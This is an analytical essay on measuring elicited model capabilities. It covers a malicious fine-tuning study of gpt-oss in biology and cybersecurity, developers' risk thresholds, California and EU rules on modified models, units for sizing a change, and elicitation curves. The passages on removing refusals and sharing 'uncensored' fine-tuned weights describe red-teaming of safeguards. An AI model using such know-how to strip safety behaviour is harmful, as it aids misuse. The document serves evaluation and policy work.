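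Fine-tuning helped very little in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its gain on a harder set, written for professionals, was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. One reason fine-tuning helped so little is that the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of the model's failures also had little to do with hacking and came from managing its time badly, struggling with its tools, and giving up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively for such work before the experiment, so a small amount of further training may have had little left to unlock.

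Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. Extra attempts use more computation without changing the model, but the number someone can make also depends on who they are. A well-resourced group searching published code for flaws could make that many, whereas intruders trying to stay unnoticed in a live system probably could not.

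The comparisons with other open models are hard to interpret because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss. The other models might have scored higher with the same treatment, so the experiment probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers could already do. It may also understate what gpt-oss itself could do, because the training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and, as the researchers acknowledge, further pretraining might add dangerous knowledge that fine-tuning did not. The results are decent evidence about what an attacker with a similar budget and amount of time could do, but weaker evidence about what thousands of people will manage over several years.

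OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either area, even after this fine-tuning. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

In biology, the High level means that a model gives novices enough extra help to create known biological threats. It makes sense to test for this by assuming an attacker with a million dollars and a team of machine-learning experts, even though no novice has either, because the person who changes the model need not be the person who uses it. Wallace and colleagues mention that people have posted "uncensored" versions of many open models for anyone to download. Once one expert has fine-tuned a model and shared it, the novice's budget hardly matters. For published weights, the limit should therefore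 reflect the most capable person who is likely to share a modified model.

The comparison with o3 was reassuring only because OpenAI considered o3 safe enough, and models have improved quickly since. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had tested was well below High in cybersecurity. But they warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods, such as ways of making a model resist harmful fine-tuning. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

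### What developers and evaluators ask for

Most published policies describe the actor in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The threshold for new kinds of weapons refers to a well-resourced team, such as one with "millions of dollars" and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic says it has in mind teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors".

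| Source | Actor | Resources or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | A skilled attacker with strong training infrastructure | A seven-figure sum in dollars for computation |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | No sum given |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team with recent PhDs | Millions of dollars for the whole program |
| OpenAI's model card | A malicious party | A "reasonable range" of feasible changes |

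Only Wallace and colleagues give a figure for the fine-tuning itself. The millions Anthropic mentions are what a team might have for an entire weapons program, and changing a model would be one part of that. Britain's AI Security Institute also describes the people it is concerned about. It warns that without thorough elicitation, testers may greatly underestimate what "skilled or malicious users" could do by unlocking hidden capabilities.

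Anthropic has become less specific about its tests. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a section on capability assessment, with a preliminary stage and a comprehensive one. The July 2026 version has no such section. It instead requires a strong argument that a model is safe, because Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. This leaves room for better methods, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

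Experience with the earlier rules may help explain the change. Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) lists ways the company had fallen short by October 2024. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step. The first policy also required a "6x scaling buffer", a margin for further growth in its models, but the company's methods couldn't predict such a margin with any confidence. One round of tests finished three days late because the staff wanted more time for elicitation, and Anthropic then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushing it. Testers are therefore also limited by staff time, which a spending limit on computation doesn't capture.

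OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company has long recognized that the released model is not the only one that matters. An earlier version of the framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, noted that fine-tuning or tailored prompts might bring out more of a model's capabilities. But when OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI did test fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss a few months later, but Adler's complaint was about what the company had promised to do, which matters most when a test would be expensive or a release is urgent.

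The revised framework also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, in a passage that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that safeguards must cover at least what the tests have shown, and probably more, though nobody can be certain how much. This is compatible with Clymer's wish for elicitation to provide an upper bound, because the two bounds concern different people. The best score a red team achieves is a lower bound on what anybody could achieve with the model, but it is an upper bound on what a particular attacker could achieve only if the red team is stronger than that attacker. A tester who reports it as an upper bound therefore needs to say whom it applies to.

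### Limits written into law

Legislators have also had to decide how much someone can change a model before it counts as a different one. Their main concern was who would be responsible for the result.

In August 2024, California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047*, which would have applied to AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. The governor vetoed it the following month. Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with a developer's duties. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes an earlier amendment that set the threshold at 25% of the computation used to train the original model.

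The European Commission chose a similar fraction in its 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act. According to its *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than one-third of the original training computation. It then has to document its own changes and new training data, but not the entire model. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission judges case by case whether a modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and presumes that it has once it passes one-third. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which it can impose fines.

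A fixed number and a fraction give similar limits for the smallest models that the Californian bill covered, but very different ones for larger models:

| Operations used to train the original | SB 1047 as passed | Earlier amendment | European guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 (15%) | 5 × 10^25 (25%) | 6.7 × 10^25 (33%) |
| 10^27 | 3 × 10^25 (3%) | 2.5 × 10^26 (25%) | 3.3 × 10^26 (33%) |

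All of these limits are far above what it takes to unlock a capability. One-third of a trillion-token pretraining run is more than 40,000 times the number of tokens used to fine-tune LIMA. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 made the model much better at reasoning but took only about 5% of the chip time of pretraining, so it would probably have stayed below the European limit if another company had done it. If a definition of capability set the modification budget at one-third of pretraining, it would imply that pretrained models can already do nearly everything their post-trained versions can.

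The European rule also depends on who does the training. The Commission treats any further development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computation it takes. The same training run can therefore create a new model if an outside company does it, but not if the original provider does. This is a sensible way to decide who has to keep the records, but it makes little sense as a description of what the weights can do, because the same training run changes them in the same way whoever does it.

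Another rule in European law does treat computation as evidence of capability. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is as capable as the most advanced models, but the provider can use benchmark results to argue that its model is less capable.

A draft of the Californian bill came much closer to a reachability definition. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2024 version, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), explains that a model would have a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to cause certain harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, that would be significantly harder to cause without it. This included capabilities that would appear only after "third-party experts" had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model. The draft specified who might modify the model, but didn't specify how many experts there were or how much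 they could spend.

The version of the bill that passed no longer defines "hazardous capability". It requires developers to take reasonable care to test whether a model, or versions that others derive from it, pose an unreasonable risk, and to describe how the tests deal with later modifications. It mentions powerful attackers only in its security requirements, under which developers would have had to protect their models against "advanced persistent threats", defined as adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. It doesn't specify whether testers should assume the same adversaries when they fine-tune the model.

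### Whether capabilities come and go with the actors

If a model's capabilities depend on who might change it, the model can gain a capability without any change to its weights. Suppose outsiders can only prompt a model, and then thieves copy it from the company's servers, which lets them fine-tune it. Under this definition, the theft gives the model every capability that the thieves' fine-tuning could unlock. The model would gain more capabilities when the price of chips fell, and might lose some if the only group able to fine-tune it broke up.

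This is a good objection to defining capability relative to an actor, but not to choosing a test budget by actor. A supporter can agree that the theft didn't change the model's capabilities and still say that it raised the risk. An elicitation curve describes the model, and who has access to the model determines which part of the curve matters. A safe takes the same time to drill open wherever it stands, but a bank needs a stronger one than a farmhouse. The Californian legislators made much the same distinction when they replaced "hazardous capability" with a duty to limit risk.

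OpenAI's High level is a level of capability, but it depends on how much a model helps novices beyond what they could do without it. The same weights could meet this standard today but not next year, if by then everyone had an equally helpful model from another company. Wallace and colleagues took this kind of comparison into account when they assessed gpt-oss, because OpenAI can do little about a model once it has published the weights. But they also caution against relying on it alone. If each of ten releases raised the best open model's score on a dangerous task by 3 points, each might look harmless compared with the one before, although together they would raise it by 30. To notice this, a developer needs a measure that doesn't change when somebody else publishes a model.

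The developer usually decides which actors are realistic, and it has a commercial reason to assume a fairly weak attacker. Stating the assumed budget, as Wallace and colleagues did, lets others disagree with it. They also plotted one of the biology scores against the number of training steps, so readers who think the budget is too large can see what a shorter run would have achieved. If the budget is too small, someone would have to fund a longer run to find out what it would achieve.

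## Which unit to measure the change in

A budget of a million dollars, a limit of 1,000 examples and a limit of 13 trained numbers all restrict how much someone can change a model, but they restrict different things. Two people may agree that only small changes count and still disagree about a particular change, because one of them counts examples and the other counts chip-hours. These are the main candidates:

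| Unit | What it tracks | Who would care |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | How much text someone adds to the question | People who can only type into a chat window |
| Prompts tried | How long someone searched | Companies that can limit their users' requests |
| Training examples | How much data someone has to collect | Anyone writing a training set by hand |
| Tokens | How much text the model processes in training | People comparing fine-tuning with pretraining |
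| Gradient steps | How many times training adjusts the weights | Researchers following a run as it progresses |
| Trained parameters | How many numbers training can change | Engineers who store and send many adapters |
| Bits | How much information the change adds | People asking what the model already contained |
| Computation | How much arithmetic the change takes | Regulators, and anyone planning a run |
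| Money | What someone has to pay | People estimating what attackers can afford |
| Expert time | How much skilled work the change takes | The same people, and testers with deadlines |

### One small training run

Suppose someone fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of 750 tokens each, about the size of the LIMA dataset. The run makes ten passes through the examples in batches of 32. It trains only a rank-1 LoRA adapter, whose two matrices are each one number wide. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* puts this adapter at 3 million parameters. Assume also that pretraining used 15 trillion tokens.

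Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to compute the model's predictions and four to work out how to adjust the weights:

6 × 8 billion × 7.5 million = 3.6 × 10^17 operations

Training an adapter takes less computation than full fine-tuning because the frozen weights aren't updated. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, LoRA uses about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. That comes to 2.4 × 10^17 operations, or ten minutes on an H100 chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists H100 rental prices from $1.38 to $12.29 an hour.

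| Unit | Size of the run |
|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 |
| Tokens processed | 7.5 million |
| Gradient steps | About 310 |
| Trained parameters | 3 million (0.04% of the model) |
| Bits, at 16 per trained parameter | 48 million |
| Operations | 2.4 × 10^17 |
| Share of pretraining computation | One part in 3 million |
| Chip rental | $0.23 to $2.05 |
| Expert time, at half an hour per example | 500 hours |

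The run is tiny compared with pretraining. But the adapter has about 230,000 times as many trained parameters as the smallest one that Morris and colleagues used to reach 91% on GSM8K. It is also about 11,000 times as long as the 4,358-bit program that brought Olmo3-32B to 72% on the same test. If specialists write the examples at $100 an hour, their work costs $50,000, more than 20,000 times the cost of renting the chip.

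The number of bits also depends on what you store. Someone could send the 1,000 examples instead of the adapter and let the recipient repeat the training. If the model's predictions compress the text to 2 bits per token, the examples take 1.5 million bits, 1/32 as many as the adapter.

### What a short prompt can contain

When no training is allowed, a limit on prompt length alone is much too permissive, though it seems the natural choice. The short prompt "Reply with Paris" will get nearly any model to name the capital of France, and prompts that look like nonsense can do the same.

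Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied this using control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with how far an input can steer a system. They start with a fixed text x_0 and allow a prompt u of up to k tokens in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that some such prompt can produce:

R_k(x_0) = { y : for some u with |u| ≤ k, the model outputs y after u + x_0 }

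A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of texts and target outputs if at most a share ε of the targets fall outside their reachable sets. The definition allows prompts that contain the target.

Bhargava and colleagues used search algorithms to find prompts that would make a single target token the model's most probable next token after a short passage from Wikipedia. With prompts of ten tokens or fewer, they could produce the passage's true next token more than 97% of the time in all three models they tested. They could produce the 75 tokens that were originally most probable at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets at random from the whole range of probabilities, they reached 46% of them with Falcon-7B. Among the targets they reached, a token's original probability had little to do with how long a prompt it needed, and four-token prompts were enough for some of the least probable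 tokens.

These results don't show that ten tokens can make a model write a correct proof. But on a multiple-choice test one token is the whole answer, so a tester who chose a new ten-token prompt for every question could probably get a high score from a model that knew nothing about the subject. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so ten of them can carry 160 bits, and choosing among four options takes only two bits. Using the same prompt for every question removes most of the problem. The answers to 1,000 four-option questions take up to 2,000 bits, and a 160-bit prompt could encode at most 80 of the answers.

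Counting tokens works even less well for soft prompts. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) left Llama-3.1-8B unchanged and trained one artificial token for each text they wanted it to produce. One token was enough to produce up to 1,568 tokens from a book, with at least 99% of them correct. The method also worked for equally long pieces of fan fiction published after the model's release, and for up to 792 tokens of random words, which the model can't have known. Nordby proposes calling a behavior "natural" to a model if one tuned token produces it, but by that definition reciting those random words would be natural. An ordinary token from Llama's vocabulary carries 17 bits, while an artificial one is a list of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each.

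Another remedy is to compare the length of the prompt with the length of the output. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, count a text from the training data as memorized only if a prompt with fewer tokens than the text can elicit it. This excludes prompts that quote the text. They acknowledge that "count from 1 to 1000" is a hard case, because this short prompt elicits a long output that the model need not have memorized. This case isn't a problem for measuring capabilities, since a model that responds correctly can count. But the comparison doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where any prompt is at least as long as the answer.

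### The cost of finding a change

A very small change can take a lot of compute to find. Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token prompts, so specifying one takes only 34 bits. Suppose a tester finds one that works after a million trials, and the model reads 100 tokens in each. Reading takes two operations per parameter per token, so the search takes 1.6 × 10^18 operations, nearly seven times as many as the adapter run.

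Schwarzschild and colleagues' search for short prompts starts with five random tokens and improves them for up to 200 steps. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. In one case, it found two tokens that made Llama-2-7B-chat produce a specific famous quotation when added to a general request for a quotation. The two tokens alone don't show how much work the search took.

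The same is true of very small adapters. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, and averaged each over three random seeds, so choosing the best learning rate for one size of adapter could take 21 runs. At 90,000 written solutions per run, finding the values for an adapter of 13 numbers would take about 1.9 million solutions.

The effort needed to find a change affects how soon someone finds it. Once it has been found, its size matters instead, because the finder can post a change as small as a two-token prompt online, and everyone else can use it without searching.

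The number of prompts tried also affects how much a failed search proves. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, give a formula for this. If a test has N possible outcomes, a tester should draw at least m random prompts:

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the tester has then seen every outcome that a random prompt produces with probability p or more. With two possible outcomes and 95% confidence, this takes 3,688 prompts if p is one in a thousand and about 3.7 million if p is one in a million. The guarantee covers only prompts drawn the same way as the tester's, so someone who searches for an unusual prompt could still find an outcome the tester missed.

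Cheng and colleagues' experiments show how much it matters how prompts are chosen. They asked three small models for stories with a given degree of formality and told them after each attempt whether the result was too formal or too informal. None of the models could cover the whole range of formality within five turns without examples, but two could when the first request included five examples. Bhargava and colleagues' models look far easier to control, largely because an algorithm chose the prompts and the target was a single token.

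### What a count of examples leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a model can attempt the same problem any number of times, so the number of examples is a poor measure of the amount of training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on 500 competition problems from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on a single problem. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

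But the model wrote 1,024 answers to the problem at every step, or about two million over 2,000 steps. If an answer averages 1,000 tokens, and each token takes two operations per parameter to write and six to train on, the run took about 2.4 × 10^19 operations. That is 100 times the computation of the adapter run, even though this run used one example instead of 1,000 and a model less than a fifth the size. The number of steps is hard to interpret too, because each step included eight weight updates.

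To choose the problem, Wang and colleagues first trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and ranked them by how much its success rate on each one varied. A count of one also leaves out this selection step. The choice mattered less than one might expect, since almost every problem they tried by itself raised the score by at least 30 points. It may matter more elsewhere. *One Sample to Rule Them All*, a 2026 paper, reports that a synthetic problem designed to combine several subjects worked better than single problems from existing sets and larger datasets, though someone had to know how to design it.

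The number of examples can also understate what someone needs when the fine-tuning relies on a stronger model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes adapters that, after training on only 100 randomly chosen problems, matched the math scores of models trained by reinforcement learning. The adapters learned to imitate those models' probabilities for each token, so they benefited from a much longer training run. An attacker without such a model to imitate might need far more than 100 problems. The s1 and LIMO sets also contain solutions from stronger models, so their counts of 1,000 and 817 examples describe what a person needs only if that person can get similar solutions.

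### Parameters and bits

Limiting the number of trained parameters can change whether a model counts as having a capability, even when the computing budget stays the same. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models with under 1.5 billion parameters on one A40 chip for less than 24 hours. Adapters of rank 8 consistently failed, while adapters of rank 256 worked well on standard instruction-tuned models. The best result was 40.0% on AIME24, a gain of 11.1 points. A tester who allowed a day of training on one chip would credit the original model with that level of capability, unless they also limited adapters to rank 8.

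Thinking Machines Lab found that rank 1 worked as well as full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning on math problems with Llama-3.1-8B. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the models and training runs differed, and Morris and colleagues also found that very small adapters help mainly larger models. But the findings make it hard to defend any particular rank as the limit. Requiring the change to be an adapter doesn't limit its size much either, since a rank 256 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 700 million parameters, nearly 9% as many as the model.

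Measuring the change in bits allows a fairer comparison between prompts, examples and adapters, but a small number of bits per parameter can still add up to a large total. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss a method that stores the difference between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version at about one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3 this would be 3 billion bits, 100 times the size of the GSM8K training set that could produce the change.

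Measuring the change in bits can also make a training run that used a lot of compute look small. Thinking Machines Lab argues that reinforcement learning supplies only about one bit per attempt, since the model learns little more than whether its answer was right. By that estimate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, received about 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million training attempts. The adapter in the example above takes up nine times as many bits, although it would take only ten minutes to train on one chip.

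### Computation, money and time

Computation is easy to estimate before a run and to compare afterward, but it doesn't reflect the quality of the data. Training on useless text takes as much computation as training on the same amount of good text. In the LIMO experiments, training on 817 selected examples worked far better than training on 100,000 from an existing collection.

Money covers data, staff and chips, so it comes closest to measuring what an attacker needs. But prices vary. At the rates IntuitionLabs lists, a million dollars buys between 81,000 and 725,000 hours on an H100. Prices also change over time, and not always downward. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median hourly price for the newest chips of $2.12 in October 2024 and $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group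 fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips and sellers also changed, but a limit in dollars still needs a date and a price per hour.

Expert time may be the main obstacle for many attackers, but it is the hardest unit to measure. A developer's own engineers might do in an afternoon what would take outsiders months.

### A fixed limit or a share of pretraining

The Codex definition sets a relative limit, requiring much less data than pretraining used. California's bill uses a fixed number of operations, while the European guidelines use a fraction of the original model's training compute. The choice between a fixed and a relative limit matters more as models grow.

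A limit set as a percentage of pretraining allows more fine-tuning as pretraining runs grow, even though programming hasn't become any harder to learn. The 100 billion tokens of code that turned GPT models into Codex would be less than 1% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run, so a 1% limit would allow all the training that taught those models to program.

Relative limits can also favor wasteful pretraining. Suppose two models both reach 80% on a task after fine-tuning on a billion tokens, but one was pretrained on a trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion. If the limit is 0.01% of pretraining, the first model may use 100 million tokens and the second 1.5 billion, so only the second has been shown to have the capability, even though the same fine-tuning had the same effect on both. Measuring the share in computation instead of tokens changes little, because when all the weights are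 trained, the number of parameters cancels out and the share of computation equals the share of tokens.

The unit determines whether a fixed limit becomes tighter or looser as models grow. A limit of 10^20 operations is enough for full fine-tuning on about 2 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model, but only 17 million tokens with a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token. A fixed number of trained parameters would instead unlock more in larger models. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of the performance of full fine-tuning, and they suggest that a handful may be enough for many tasks at a trillion parameters.

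A fixed limit makes more sense for misuse, because an attacker's budget doesn't grow when a developer spends more on pretraining. A limit relative to pretraining has some appeal for asking where a capability came from, but most of pretraining has nothing to do with the task. It would be better to compare the change with what it takes to learn the task without the model, as task complexity does.

### Choosing a unit

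Money and expert time are the best units for a developer about to publish a model's weights, as long as they include the search, the data and access to any stronger model that helped. If outsiders can only send prompts, the number of prompts they can try matters more, because the developer can limit it. Someone worried about what a model might do in ordinary use should count prompts drawn as nearly as possible from the requests the model will receive. Bits suit people who want to know how much of a skill the model already contained, provided the same change has to work for all the questions.

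A count of examples is often good enough for comparing two models. If both models train on the same examples for the same number of passes, who chose the examples or wrote the answers matters much less, though solutions written by one model may suit closely related models better than others.

Testers can also report more than one unit. A training log normally contains the numbers of examples, tokens, steps, trained parameters and chip-hours, so publishing all of them takes little extra work. Failed searches and hours of expert work are easier to lose track of, so someone has to record them during testing.

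## How performance rises with examples, steps and trained parameters

Drawing an elicitation curve usually takes many training runs. The tester chooses a unit, such as training examples, changes the model by several amounts, and measures the score after each change. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, did this for 30 tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 randomly chosen examples of each task. On some tasks the model hardly improved until the training set reached a certain size and then improved a lot, while on others its accuracy rose with only 50 examples. Two tasks with similar scores before fine-tuning could have very different curves.

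### Reading a curve

The made-up model from earlier had a starting score of 5%. It scored 60% after fine-tuning on 50 examples and 90% after 50,000, so its curve begins to rise somewhere before 50 examples. People usually plot the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width, because 50 more examples matter much more to someone who has 50 than to someone who has 5,000. The slope is then the gain per tenfold increase. This model gains 30 points over the three tenfold increases from 50 to 50,000, an average of 10 points each. Most curves end in a plateau, but these measurements don't show whether 90% is the plateau or whether 500,000 examples would raise the score further.

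To compare tasks, researchers often convert scores into the performance gap recovered. If S(b) is the score after a change of size b, S(0) is the starting score and S_ref is the reference for full performance, then:

G(b) = (S(b) − S(0)) / (S_ref − S(0))

With 90% as the reference, 50 examples recover (60 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 65%, of this model's gap.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* reports that accuracy follows a power law in the number of examples, so each tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by the same factor. This can hold for only part of the curve, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If ten times the data raises accuracy from 20% to 30%, the next two tenfold increases would raise it to 45% and 67.5%, and a third would raise it to about 101%.

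A curve of score against training steps needs only one training run, which supplies all the points. But many runs lower the learning rate as they near their planned end, so the score after 100 steps of a 1,000-step run may be lower than the final score of a run planned for 100 steps.

When a larger training set lowers the score, Je and Raffel use the best score from a smaller set instead, since anyone could leave out the extra examples. This fits a reachability definition, in which a larger budget can only add capabilities. However, keeping the highest of several noisy scores raises the curve slightly.

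### What counts as full performance

Je and Raffel use human performance as their reference, or the model's best observed score if that is higher. This worked for their 30 tasks, but on MMLU and a large set of medical entrance questions the model stayed below about 75% of the human level even with 10,000 examples. A curve that levels off at 75% may mean that the model has reached its limit, or that it needs a kind of training nobody has tried.

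If the reference is another training run, the number of examples in that run matters. The Alignment Forum post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* compares methods that use no correct answers with fine-tuning on correct answers. The best methods without correct answers recovered 91% to 99% of the gap when the training set had about 2,000 examples. This result no longer held with about 30,000 examples, because fine-tuning on correct answers had improved more than the other methods. The percentage of the gap recovered therefore means little unless the tester also reports the two scores that define the gap.

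### Badly tuned and unlucky runs

A flat curve may result from poor training settings. The blog post *Beyond the Lottery Ticket* trained a random 1% of a model's parameters by reinforcement learning and froze the rest. With the right learning rate, this matched full fine-tuning. At some other learning rates, the scores showed no early improvement, and the author stopped those runs. A tester who had tried only those rates would have found no sign of the capability. The best rate also changes with the number of trained parameters, so a tester should search for it again at each size, as Morris and colleagues did for their 13-number adapters.

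*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) reports that adding a few solved examples to the prompt during fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points for the same spending on labels.

Searching over settings creates the opposite risk, that the best score is partly luck. Suppose a model can answer half of all questions of some kind, and a tester tries 21 settings that make no real difference, testing each on 100 questions. If the errors are independent, the best of the 21 scores will be around 59%. Barnes's advice to keep development and test questions separate therefore applies to training settings as well as prompts.

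Luck also affects results through the seed, a number that determines a run's random choices, such as the order of its examples. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, note that identical fine-tuning configurations can produce different results. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks the scores from different seeds form two clusters, one high and one low. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes similar behavior in small models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, pretrained from ten seeds at each size. A model gained a skill suddenly when it learned to attend to the right earlier tokens, and the timing was partly random.

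If 30% of fine-tuning runs succeed and the rest fail completely, there is a 34% chance that three runs all fail and a 4% chance that nine all fail. The average can be a score that no run got, so it is better to plot each run separately. Under a reachability definition, one success is enough to show the capability, provided that the successful model does well again on new questions.

### A few trained parameters

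*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly selected parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern held across different kinds of task, model families and model sizes, and also when the models could use more computation per answer.

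A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relationship. With P trained parameters, on a base-10 logarithmic scale, it has the form:

G(P) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ P − m)))

Here m marks the point where the model has recovered half the gap, and k sets the steepness. Suppose 50 parameters recover 50% and 5,000 recover 95%. Then m is log₁₀ 50, or about 1.70. For G to be 95%, k(log₁₀ P − m) has to equal ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. Since 5,000 is two tenfold increases above 50, k is half of that, about 1.47. The formula then gives the other values:

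| Trained parameters | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 500 | 81% |
| 5,000 | 95% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

Going from 50 to 500 parameters adds 31 points, while going from 5,000 to 50,000 adds 4. Some curve of this form always fits two measurements exactly, so testing the shape takes at least a third. The value for 500 parameters also depends a good deal on the two measurements used. It is 92% if 10 parameters recover half the gap and 1,000 recover 95%, but 74% if those recoveries take 100 and 10,000 parameters. Each measured count is only an upper bound on the number needed, because a smaller, better-chosen set of parameters might recover as much.

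In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained 200 parameters, which a random projection turned into changes across the whole of RoBERTa, an earlier language model. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, this reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. The result sounds more impressive as a share of the score than as a share of the improvement over always giving the more common answer. If full fine-tuning scored 90% and always giving the more common answer scored 68%, a model at 81% would have 90% of the full score but only 59% of the improvement.

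Randomly choosing which parameters to train doesn't seem to hurt performance much. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* reports that training a small random share of a model's parameters was competitive with training LoRA adapters of similar size.

Morris and colleagues' results on harder mathematics show how much the curve depends on the model. These are average scores on six tests after reinforcement learning:

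| Model | Numbers trained | Average score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | None | 32.7 | 0% |
| | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| | 252 | 45.0 | 80% |
| | All | 48.0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 40.3 | 0% |
| | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| | All | 55.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | None | 37.2 | 0% |
| | 196 | 43.7 | 29% |
| | 392 | 52.8 | 70% |
| | All | 59.5 | 100% |

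Training only 196 parameters recovered 87% of the gap between the scores for no training and full training in one 7-billion-parameter model, but only 29% in another. Morris and colleagues took both of those scores from another team's work. If that team tuned its runs less thoroughly than they tuned theirs, the table overstates how much of the gap was recovered.

Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, so an early rise in performance could partly reflect familiarity with the test. They also suggest that training so few parameters may mainly teach a model to write longer answers. Models with more trained parameters did tend to write longer answers, so some of the gain may come from extra computation per answer.

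### Estimating how many examples a task needs

Someone planning to fine-tune a model would like to know how performance will rise with the number of labeled examples before paying for thousands of them. Je and Raffel estimate this from 32. They first run the model on up to 2,500 unlabeled questions, then label 32 chosen at random from the 10% on which it is least confident. For each labeled example, they compute the gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the weights. They then take the cosine similarity of every pair of gradients, which is 1 if two examples push the weights the same way and 0 if the directions are unrelated. If the gradients mostly point in similar directions, a few examples should be enough to teach or unlock the task.

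The median similarity, c, gives an estimate of the area under the task's curve after rescaling both axes to run from 0 to 1. The area is 1 if the model reaches full performance at once, and close to 0 if it improves only at the very end. For Llama 3.1 8B the fitted line is:

Area = 0.545c + 0.310

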